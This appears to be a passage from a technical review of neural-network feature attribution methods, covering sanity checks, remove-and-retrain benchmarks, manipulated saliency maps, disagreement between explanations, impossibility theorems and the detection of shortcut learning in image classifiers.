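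The researchers tested this on a digit classifier with 98.3% accuracy, using one encoding in which 0 means black and another in which 0 means white. Maps from the gradient and guided backpropagation were identical for both encodings, while those from gradient times input and LRP differed. Integrated gradients maps also differed when the baseline was 0 in both encodings, but matched when it was black in both. The researchers then shifted the pixel values in a checkerboard pattern, and the checkerboard appeared in the integrated gradients map even with the black baseline. By fitting the shift to one image and its gradient, they could also make a hand-drawn cat appear in a digit's map.

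For integrated gradients, this is another form of the baseline problem. If the baseline is given the same shift as the input, x − x′ and the gradients along the path don't change, so the scores don't either. Gradient times input has no baseline to adjust. Guided backpropagation passes this test, which shows that passing is weak evidence about what a map reflects.

### Removing pixels and retraining

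Another way to check a map is to blank out the pixels it ranks highest and see how far the network's accuracy falls. But networks do badly on pictures full of blank pixels, whichever ones are missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect on ImageNet in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour cut a network's accuracy from 76.68% to about 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures rather than from lost information.

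Their benchmark, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), includes this retraining. For each method, the researchers ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top fraction with the average colour, and trained five new networks from scratch. Removing the pixels that a good method ranks highest should lower accuracy more than removing pixels at random.

| Ranking | ImageNet accuracy with the top 90% of pixels removed |
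|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge filter | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad (variance of noisy gradients) | 10.41% |

The three basic methods did worse than random rankings, and ordinary SmoothGrad was no better. Hooker and colleagues write that this was true of the basic methods at every fraction of pixels removed, but their results show that guided backpropagation did slightly better than random when 10% of the pixels were removed.

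Part of the poor result comes from ranking pixels from the most positive score to the most negative, which treated a pixel with a strong negative effect as least important. When the researchers squared the scores, so that only their size mattered, each basic method did slightly better than chance. Squaring alone doesn't explain the large gains in the last two rows.

A deeper problem is that retraining produces a different network. Take again the model f = x₁ with data in which x₂ always equals x₁. A perfect attribution ranks x₁ first, but after x₁ is removed, a new model can use x₂ and lose no accuracy, so the perfect attribution gets no credit. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and recommend removing several fractions of the features, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information is removed. This helps locate information in the data, but it doesn't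 show which copy the original network used.

The benchmark also favours smooth maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM slightly beat the researchers' own method. They suspected this was because its maps were smoother, and the gap closed when they smoothed theirs. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two winning methods appeared to remove whole objects.

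### Changing the map but not the prediction

An attacker can also produce a misleading map by altering the image. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou made small changes to photographs that kept the predicted label the same but produced a very different map. Dombrowski and colleagues made the map match a target picture chosen in advance. Sarpong and Commey consider it well documented that such attacks can produce arbitrary maps with negligible changes to the prediction. These attacks don't alter the network, so they don't need a dishonest developer, unlike the attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP.

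Such attacks are possible because a function's slope can change sharply where its value hardly moves. Take

f(x) = x + 0.01 × sin(1000x)

Consider the function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x). At x = 0, the output is 0 and the slope is 11. At x = π/1000, or about 0.00314, the output is also about 0.00314, but the slope is −9. A gradient method therefore correctly gives a strong positive effect at the first point and a strong negative effect at the second, although the output has barely changed. With thousands of pixels, an attacker can search for a nearby image whose slopes form a chosen picture when displayed as an attribution map.

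Researchers often measure a method's robustness by how much its maps differ between an image and others numerically close to it. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that this confuses the method's weakness with the network's. A map that changes along with the network's answer may be accurate. In one of their examples, adding random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel made the network misclassify about half of the copies, and noise of up to 0.06 made it misclassify 85%, although the copies stayed numerically close to the original.

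Kiourti and colleagues propose comparing maps only for inputs that the network treats alike. They count an image as similar if it is close to the original and its score for the predicted class differs by at most a threshold δ. To find such images, they train a generator for each original. This is fairer to the attribution method, but it doesn't fully separate the two weaknesses. The two points in the example above have almost the same output, so they would count as similar, and the gradient would be rated poorly even though the slopes at those points really do differ. Kiourti and colleagues also set δ high in their experiments, so the predicted class is the main restriction on the output.

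It may not matter much to a user where the fault lies. A slope that reverses within a few thousandths of a unit is accurate only over a range too small to be useful.

### When methods disagree

Even without an attacker, two methods can conflict on the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought the raw scores from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs. One interviewee described two explanations of the same loan denial that disagreed on whether the applicant's bankruptcy counted towards the denial or against it.

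The researchers turned these answers into measures. The simplest compares the k highest-ranked features of two explanations:

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

If two lists of five features share three, the agreement is 0.6. Stricter versions of this measure also require the shared features to have the same rank or sign. The scores need to be compared with chance, since two random rankings of ten features would share half of their top five on average. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets and eight models, and found frequent disagreement across types of model and data. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation in that work was below 0.5.

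Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Some disagreement between attribution methods is unavoidable because they compute different things. For the pedestrian function at (1, 1), the gradient is 0 for both inputs, while integrated gradients with baseline (0, 0) assign ½ to each. Both results are correct. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which explanation is correct usually makes no sense. That is true of the scores in the abstract, but people normally consult them to answer a specific question. A loan officer who wants to know whether the model would still deny the loan without the bankruptcy can test this by changing that entry and running the model again.

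*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree about them. Agreement alone doesn't make the explanations right, since two methods can share a mistake. The agreement may also come from training making the model closer to linear, because gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values all coincide for a linear model with a baseline of zero.

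### Tasks with a planted answer

Researchers can't settle these disputes with natural data because nobody knows independently what the network uses. Hooker and colleagues remark that anyone who knew this would have no need to estimate it. A hand-drawn outline shows where the object is, but the network may rely on the background. Researchers can measure the effect of any change to the image, but they still have to decide which changes define a pixel's importance.

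One way around this is to build a task whose answer lies in a known part of the input. Yona and Greenfeld made each picture from two small photographs, one from a group of classes that included espresso and the other from a group that included baboons. The network had to name the item from the first group, wherever it appeared. In the examples they show, the gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for a random network. However, the trained network was right only about 77% of the time, so it may not always have used the intended half. The test is also coarse, because we know which photograph contains the answer but not which pixels within it matter.

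Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset with 16 features. Only four carry information about the label, but all 16 contain the same random noise. The researchers removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones, and accuracy fell quickly when the model was not retrained. They took this as proof that tests without retraining are misleading, since removing uninformative features should not hurt the model.

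But a model can depend on a feature that carries no information about the label. In a version with two features, let x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, where η is a random disturbance and the label depends only on z. The best model computes x₁ − x₂, which equals z. Although x₂ alone is useless for predicting the label, subtracting it cancels the disturbance. Removing x₂ leaves z + η and causes errors. The 12 features in the larger dataset can serve the same purpose, so the fall in accuracy without retraining may correctly reflect what the original model used.

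To check a claim about what a network has learned, the designer of a test therefore has to control which patterns the network can use, as well as which patterns in the data predict the answer. Reimers and colleagues did this by building a network that could detect only one of seven equally predictive patterns.

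## Can an attribution score tell us how the output would change?

A loan applicant who sees a large positive score for income will probably conclude that a slightly higher income would have raised the model's output. An engineer who sees a score of zero for the background of a street scene may conclude that changing the background wouldn't affect the pedestrian detector. Both are predicting how a model would respond to a different input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such predictions can fail to improve on random guessing when they rely on a family of methods that includes integrated gradients and SHAP.

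### Opposite behaviour with the same score

The problem arises even with a single feature z, whose baseline is 0 and whose input value is 1. Model A computes f(z) = z. Model B computes f(z) = 4z for z up to 0.5 and f(z) = 3 − 2z for larger z.

| z | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1 (input) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Both outputs rise by 1 between the baseline and the input. Because z is the only feature, completeness requires its score to equal the whole rise, so z scores 1 in both models. In model B, the slope is 4 over half the path and −2 over the other half, so integrated gradients gives 4 × ½ − 2 × ½ = 1. Yet raising z from 1 to 1.1 increases A's output by 0.1 and reduces B's by 0.2, so we can't predict the direction of the change from the score alone.

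Model B is an ordinary small network. Two rectified linear units compute it exactly:

B(z) = 4 × max(0, z) − 6 × max(0, z − 0.5)

A feature can also score zero even though changing it would change the output. Suppose that a third model computes 2z for z up to 0.5 and 2 − 2z above that. Its output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so z scores 0, just as it would in a model that ignored z. But lowering z from 1 to 0.5 would raise the output from 0 to 1.

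Each of these scores correctly gives the effect of replacing the baseline value with the input value, but it is a mistake to use the score to predict the effect of a different change.

### The theorem and its proof

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The question might be "Does the output rise if this feature increases slightly?" The user sees only the scores and answers yes or no by any rule, possibly a random one. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering yes among all the models for which yes is correct. Specificity is the lowest probability of answering no among all the models for which no is correct.

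A user who ignores the scores and says yes with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. The theorem states that no rule for reading the scores of a complete and linear method can beat this:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Linearity has the same meaning here as in the axioms for Shapley values.

The result assumes a class of possible models rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere, and a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood the question is about. If we move the baseline in the example from 0 to 0.9, model A scores 0.1 and model B scores −0.2, and both signs are now correct. But a richer class also contains models that bend between 0.9 and 1, and their scores can again have the wrong sign.

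The proof constructs a pair of models like A and B for any set of scores. It uses models that add up a separate function of each feature, g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … Linearity allows us to score each function by itself, and completeness then fixes the result:

score of j = gⱼ(xⱼ) − average of gⱼ over the baseline

For any target score c, we can choose a function gⱼ that rises near the input, then raise or lower its values elsewhere until its baseline average equals gⱼ(xⱼ) − c. We can do the same with a function that falls near the input. The two models then have identical scores, but a small increase in xⱼ raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other. Any rule for predicting from the scores whether the output will rise gives "yes" with the same probability p for both models, so its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p.

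### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem uses worst-case sensitivity and specificity, so it would hold even if only one network in a million behaved like model B. It also assumes that the user knows nothing about the model apart from the scores. Someone who knows that the model is linear, or that its output never falls as income rises, can safely infer the direction of change from a score.

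A simple example gives a rough idea of how often a score might mislead in less extreme cases. Suppose that a model has one feature, and that its graph between the baseline and the input consists of two straight pieces of equal width, with slopes drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The score has the sign of the average slope, but the effect of a small change at the input depends only on the slope of the second piece, where the input lies. The signs differ when the first slope is steeper and points the other way, which happens a quarter of the time. The error rate rises as the function bends more often, reaching a third with four pieces and approaching a half with very many.

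A sign that is right three times in four would still be useful, and training does not draw slopes at random, so experiments matter more than this calculation for anyone working with real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on tabular and image data and tested how well attribution scores predicted the answers to yes-or-no questions about the networks' behaviour. They plotted the results as ROC curves, which show sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold for answering yes changes. Random guessing gives a diagonal line. SHAP and integrated gradients were often close to that line, and the plain gradient did better. Attribution scores can therefore fail on trained networks as well as on functions built for a proof, although such experiments can't show how common the failure is in general.

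The theorem does not apply to the gradient because the gradient lacks completeness. At z = 1 the gradient is 1 for model A and −2 for model B, both correct for a small change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable within a small enough neighbourhood, whose size depends on the network. If the slope reverses within a tiny distance, as it does for x + 0.01 sin(1000x), the gradient does not reliably predict the effect of larger steps.

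### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users decide exactly which change they care about, then run the model on changed inputs. For models A and B, comparing the outputs at 1 and 1.1 shows how each model responds to that change. For a region of possible changes, users can sample inputs from the region and run the model on each one. Checking every combination of changes is practical only for a few features, since each extra feature at least doubles the number of combinations.

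Searching through every combination of pixels in a photograph is infeasible, but testing one specific change takes only one extra run of the model, which is far less computation than LIME needs. Specifying the change is harder. A bank can edit the income field and resubmit the application, but a dermatologist who wants to know how a lesion's symmetry affects the output has to choose one of many ways to repaint the lesion. An attribution map can suggest which edits to try first, as long as the user relies on the results of those edits rather than on the map.

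Some attribution methods are meant to give recourse, which means pointing people towards a change that would alter the decision. Fokkema and colleagues (2023) prove that no single method can always do this and also be robust, meaning that a small change in the input never causes a large change in the scores.

An example with one feature shows the conflict. Suppose a bank approves an application when x is at most −1 or at least 1, and an applicant can change x by at most 1. An applicant at −0.5 has to lower x, and one at 0.5 has to raise it, so a useful score must be negative at −0.5 and positive at 0.5. If the score varies smoothly, it must be 0 somewhere in between, and an applicant at that point gets no direction, even though they could change x enough to be approved. Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. A method could avoid this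 problem by returning several attributions, so that an applicant at 0 would learn that either direction works.

### Equally accurate networks with different rankings

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns models that have the same scores but behave differently. The reverse can also happen, since f = x₁ and f = x₂ have different scores but give the same output on data where the two features are always equal. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called such situations the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

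Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, looked for this effect in neural networks. They trained pools of 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and two sets of small images. In separate pools, they varied only the starting weights, only the order of the training examples, or only dropout, which switches off random units during training. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within a set margin of the best in the pool, using margins from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. For each pair of these networks, they took the inputs to which both gave the same label and compared the features that scored highest under the gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP.

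Networks with similar accuracy and the same answer could still have different top features. On the tabular data, changing the starting weights generally produced the least overlap in top features, while on images the source of the randomness mattered less. Accuracy was of little use for detecting these differences. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the standard deviation of accuracy within a pool was at most 0.5 percentage points. Pools with more near-best networks did not necessarily show greater differences in top features.

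Apicella and colleagues caution that low overlap does not prove that two networks have different causal mechanisms. Models A and B show that networks with high overlap can also have different mechanisms. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies only SHAP to models whose predictions agree, and traces the remaining differences in their feature scores to the type of model.

Some instability comes from calculating the scores, not from training. For large models, SHAP tools estimate Shapley values from random samples, so two runs on the same model can differ. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) measured this for a transformer trained on tabular data. On two datasets, the feature that usually ranked first did so in about 96–97% of runs. On a third, a credit dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs under random sampling. Anyone comparing retrained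 networks should therefore first repeat the calculation on one of them.

### A theorem about correlated features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this disagreement into a theorem. They consider rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average size of each feature's SHAP score across a dataset, and ask for three properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives feature j a higher importance than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
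- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair and allows no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of integrated gradients.)

Suppose retraining can produce two models, f and f′, that rank j and k in opposite orders. A complete ranking has to put either j or k first, say j. If the ranking is also stable, it puts j first for f′ too. But f′ gives k the higher importance, so a faithful ranking would have to put k first. No ranking can therefore be complete, stable and faithful. Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks each logical step.

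(They describe the earlier theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That is wrong, since SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.)

This proof relies almost entirely on the assumption that two models disagree, so its practical importance depends on how often retraining produces such models. Caraker and colleagues show that this disagreement must occur when two features play interchangeable roles in the data. Swapping the two inputs in any model that favours j produces a model that favours k and is just as accurate on average.

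Correlation between two features is not enough to make their order of importance unstable. The researchers trained 50 XGBoost models on a breast cancer dataset. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Two measurements of tumour size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance differed in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed order in only 2% of comparisons. On data from the lender Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs had an unstable order.

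### How common unstable rankings are

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 in either direction, and counted a pair as unstable if more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. They found correlated pairs in 71 datasets (92%) and at least one unstable pair in 52 (68%). Unstable pairs appeared in 12 of the 34 datasets with fewer than 20 features, and in 40 of the 43 with 20 or more.

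The paper's introduction presents the 68% as the share of datasets where the "most important feature" changes, but a dataset qualified if any correlated pair was unstable, even one near the bottom of the ranking. Caraker and colleagues call the figure a conservative lower bound because testing 20 models often misses a borderline pair. However, the more pairs a dataset has, the more likely it is to qualify by chance. They calculate that a pair that truly reverses order in only 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of counting as unstable. If a dataset had 20 such pairs that varied independently, the chance that at least one would count as unstable would be 1 − 0.925²⁰, or about 79%.

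The survey covered only tree models, and the paper's numerical theory is mainly about them too. For boosted trees, the theory predicts that when two features have correlation ρ, the favoured one gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other. At a correlation of 0.9 the predicted ratio is 5.3, but the ratio in the paper's simulations was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. There is no such formula for neural networks, and the theorem applies to them only if different training runs favour different features.

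The direct evidence on neural networks comes from one experiment with 20 small networks on the breast cancer data. Of the 435 pairs of features, 87% were unstable, compared with 37% for XGBoost. When the SHAP scores of a single network were recalculated 20 times, only 11% of pairs were unstable, and 4% with more background data, so most of the instability came from training rather than from noise in the SHAP estimates. The comparison with XGBoost is less reliable, because each XGBoost run also used a different split between training and test data. With a fixed split, the XGBoost figure fell to 23%.

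Caraker and colleagues also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, five times and compared how much attention the words in neighbouring pairs received. Which word received more was unstable across the five runs for 14.5% of the pairs. They call this result preliminary, and attention weights are not attribution scores, so the theorem has little experimental support in language models so far.

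### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose allowing ties in the ranking. They train several models, average each feature's importance over them, and report a tie when the difference between two features is too small to distinguish from chance. The deployed model stays the same. In simulated data, averaging over 25 models reduced disagreement about pairs of correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%.

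Real data can require many more models. For worst perimeter and worst area, the order differed 45% of the time with single models and 30% of the time with averages of 25 models. The paper reports no disagreement with averages of 50, but the pool had only 50 models, so every such average presumably contained the same ones. The paper's formula suggests that it would take about 120 models to reduce the error rate for this pair to 5%.

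The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce rather than how a particular model behaves. This suits a biologist looking for genes worth studying. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge the difference, and advise people who are debugging a deployed model to report that model's own scores with a warning about instability. If training produces f = x₁ half the time and f = x₂ the other half, the interventional SHAP scores at (1, 1) are ½ and 0 for the first model and 0 and ½ for the second. They average to ¼ and ¼, the same scores that conditional SHAP gives to either model alone. But if the bank has deployed f = x₁, changing x₂ will not affect anyone's application.

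## Do explanations reveal that a model relies on the wrong feature?

An engineer might still notice a problem from an attribution score that can't predict the effect of a change. If the attribution map for a pedestrian detector highlights the kerb instead of the person, the engineer has a reason to investigate before the car goes on the road. The engineer would usually suspect a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection with it in the world. Ordinary tests often miss shortcuts because the test images tend to come from the same collection as the training images and contain the same accidental correlation.

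Researchers call a model that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse in Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how Pfungst discovered the horse's method in the early 1900s with a simple intervention. When the questioner didn't know the answer, the horse failed, because it had been reading cues in the questioner's posture. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) mentions a well-known case in machine learning, a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

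Vandenburgh argues that it matters how such a model gets its answers, even if they are usually right. Someone who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock at 8:14, for example, has a true belief but doesn't know the time. High accuracy can also be easy to achieve. If a disease affects 2% of patients, a model that never reports it is right 98% of the time.

### A tag on horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known success for attribution. It compares a deep network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising an image, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both models recognised horses well. But on some photographs, the deep network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider, while the other model's map highlighted the lower left corner,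 which contained a tag naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed before.

The researchers then cut the tag out of the pictures, which greatly weakened the Fisher-vector model's "horse" score but hardly affected the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector model's classification from "car" to "horse". These edits, rather than the map, established that the tag affected the output of the Fisher-vector model, which is not a deep network.

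The deep network had a different shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed it when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye, but found it with a program that groups maps with similar patterns. One group of aeroplane pictures had high scores along the borders, where software had added padding to make the photographs square. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

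### Marks outside the lungs

Vandenburgh's example of the Covid-19 detector comes from experiments by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained networks in the same way as several published systems. The 408 X-rays of patients with Covid-19 came from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 X-rays of patients without it came from one American hospital. Any difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label. The networks did well on unseen X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

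The attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also frequently highlighted laterality markers (letters that show the left or right side of the body) and arrows drawn on the published images. Other highlighted areas included the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

To test whether the markers affected the predictions, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between Covid-positive and Covid-negative X-rays. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of Covid-19, and one typical of the negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect, so editing alone didn't explain the result. Moving the collarbones up to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, which confirmed that the networks used the patient's position.

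The test on Spanish X-rays had already shown that something was wrong, and the maps helped to suggest what it was. Testing on outside data can't replace this kind of investigation, because some shortcuts work in more than one hospital. For example, DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in both datasets, so a model could use a difference in infection rates between men and women without detecting any disease.

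Maps without such edits don't establish whether a model relies on the features they highlight. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, the maps consistently highlighted relevant parts of the lungs, but they also highlighted heart-monitor wires, tubes and written annotations, which the paper describes only as possible shortcuts.

### Watermarks that make no difference

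A tag is a bright, sharp-edged object, so a map might highlight it whether or not the model uses it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this in *Feature salience* (2026) with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three training sets. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so it helped to predict the label. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, on none.

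Networks trained on the first set learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, the chance that a random dog gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat, was 0.92 on similar pictures but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The researchers divided the average attribution inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. For all three kinds of network, this ratio was about 2 when the test picture had a watermark and about 1 when it didn't. The highest ratios came from networks trained on pictures without watermarks.

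Across five attribution methods, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45–67% of the variation in this ratio. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2–3%. One of the methods was LRP with the settings that had exposed the horse tag.

These results don't prove that the maps don't depend on the model. Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the scores, and keeping them might have distinguished the networks better. A network trained on the evenly distributed watermark may also need to detect it to cancel its effect on the pixels underneath. In the horse experiment, two models received the same photograph and only one map highlighted the tag, but the models differed too much for a clean comparison.

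Even so, a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model depends on it, which fits the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues. The horse and Covid-19 findings still hold because the researchers changed the suspect marks and reran the models.

### Known and unknown shortcuts

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes the stronger claim that, in extreme cases, explaining the prediction for a single test image can expose a shortcut. In the horse and Covid-19 cases, the researchers were looking for problems and recognised the ones they found, but an engineer who receives a finished model may not know what to look for.

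Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built models with known shortcuts to study this situation. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and for each set they added a signal to the training images of one class: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for instance, the letters "MGH" marked children who had not reached puberty.

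To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often its answer switched to the marked class. They classified a model as having the shortcut if more than 85% of answers switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did. Anyone who already suspects a particular signal can run this test without an attribution method, so attribution maps would be most valuable for shortcuts that nobody suspects.

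The researchers scored the similarity of maps on an index where 0.2 to 0.4 means weak visual similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 means moderate. The ideal map for a model with the shortcut highlights only the tag. The results for the hand X-rays were:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with shortcut, tagged image, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
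| Normal model, tagged image, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Model with shortcut against normal model, untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the model didn't. For dogs, the plain gradient's map was slightly closer to the ideal for the normal model (0.76) than for the model with the shortcut (0.71). None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

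The last row represents an engineer who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the shortcut. The two models' maps did differ, because by the paper's own scale they had only weak similarity for three of the four methods. But the difference would probably be of little use to the engineer, who has no normal model to compare with and sees nothing in the map that looks like a tag.

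They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants were warned about possible shortcuts. Besides SmoothGrad, the experiment included TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user specifies, and a method that lists the most influential training images. The table gives the median answers.

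| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad made people somewhat more cautious about the faulty model, but their median rating was 3, the middle of the scale. Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the model.

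Later methods try to detect unknown shortcuts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations from models with and without a shortcut, and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) pools attributions over named parts of many images, such as sky or grass, and detects shortcuts that appear in only a small fraction of the images. Pooling makes a rare pattern easier to notice, but only if the list of parts includes the relevant one.

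The shortcut may also be missing from the image under investigation. In an experiment from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a red patch and then mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. Grad-CAM couldn't show the reason because the picture contained no patch. The researchers found the reason by tracing the output to the most influential training images and to the regions that mattered within them.

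### Where but not what

A heat map assigns scores to locations in an image. If it highlights a skin lesion, the network may be responding to the lesion's colour, texture, outline or size, and the map looks much the same in each case.

Two neighbouring pixels are enough to show why. Suppose that one model measures their total brightness and another measures the edge between them:

brightness model = p₁ + p₂

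edge model = p₁ − p₂

When p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0, both models output 1. With a black baseline, integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all give the pixels scores of 1 and 0 for both models. Yet if p₂ rises to 1, the brightness model outputs 2 and the edge model outputs 0. The plain gradient distinguishes the models, with scores of 1 and 1 for the brightness model and 1 and −1 for the edge model, but a map that shows only absolute values is the same for both.

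Some shortcuts are not confined to one region of a picture. Clark and colleagues also trained networks to tell animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animal pictures and brightening half of the vehicle pictures. The networks used this difference, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the label. Because the shortcut affected every pixel, the researchers measured how much attribution went to brightness as opposed to colour. For most methods, this amount depended on how bright the test picture was, and hardly at all on whether the network had learned the shortcut.

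To find out what a network responds to, researchers have to change one property at a time, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they moved the collarbones. Another approach, used in *UNBOX* (2026), is to refine a text description until it strongly activates a chosen class, using only the classifier's output probabilities. For "daisy", the description pointed to background vegetation instead of the flower's shape. Such descriptions suggest a possible cue, which researchers can then test by editing images.

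### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

Many medical-imaging studies judge maps by whether they highlight the disease. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven methods with radiologists on ten conditions. Two radiologists outlined each condition to provide the reference, and a separate group drew its own outlines to show how well people agree. The researchers turned each heat map into an outline by keeping the areas above a threshold, and scored the match as:

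overlap = area inside both outlines / area inside either outline

They also recorded how often the map's highest point fell inside the reference outline, which they call the hit rate.

Grad-CAM was generally the best method. Averaged over the ten conditions, its overlap was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% lower. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. Grad-CAM did worst on small and irregular shapes. Its grid is 14 by 14, so on an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide each cell covers a square about 143 pixels wide. But Grad-CAM matched the reference better than the radiologists did for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). On consolidation its overlap was 56.1% higher.

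For support devices such as tubes, the network's AUROC was 0.969, yet Grad-CAM's highest point landed on the device only 35.7% of the time. The network may have recognised devices from something else in the image, or it may have used the devices while the map highlighted something else. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't distinguish between these two possibilities. If a network relied on a shortcut, an accurate map would score badly in their test, even though it would show an engineer the shortcut.

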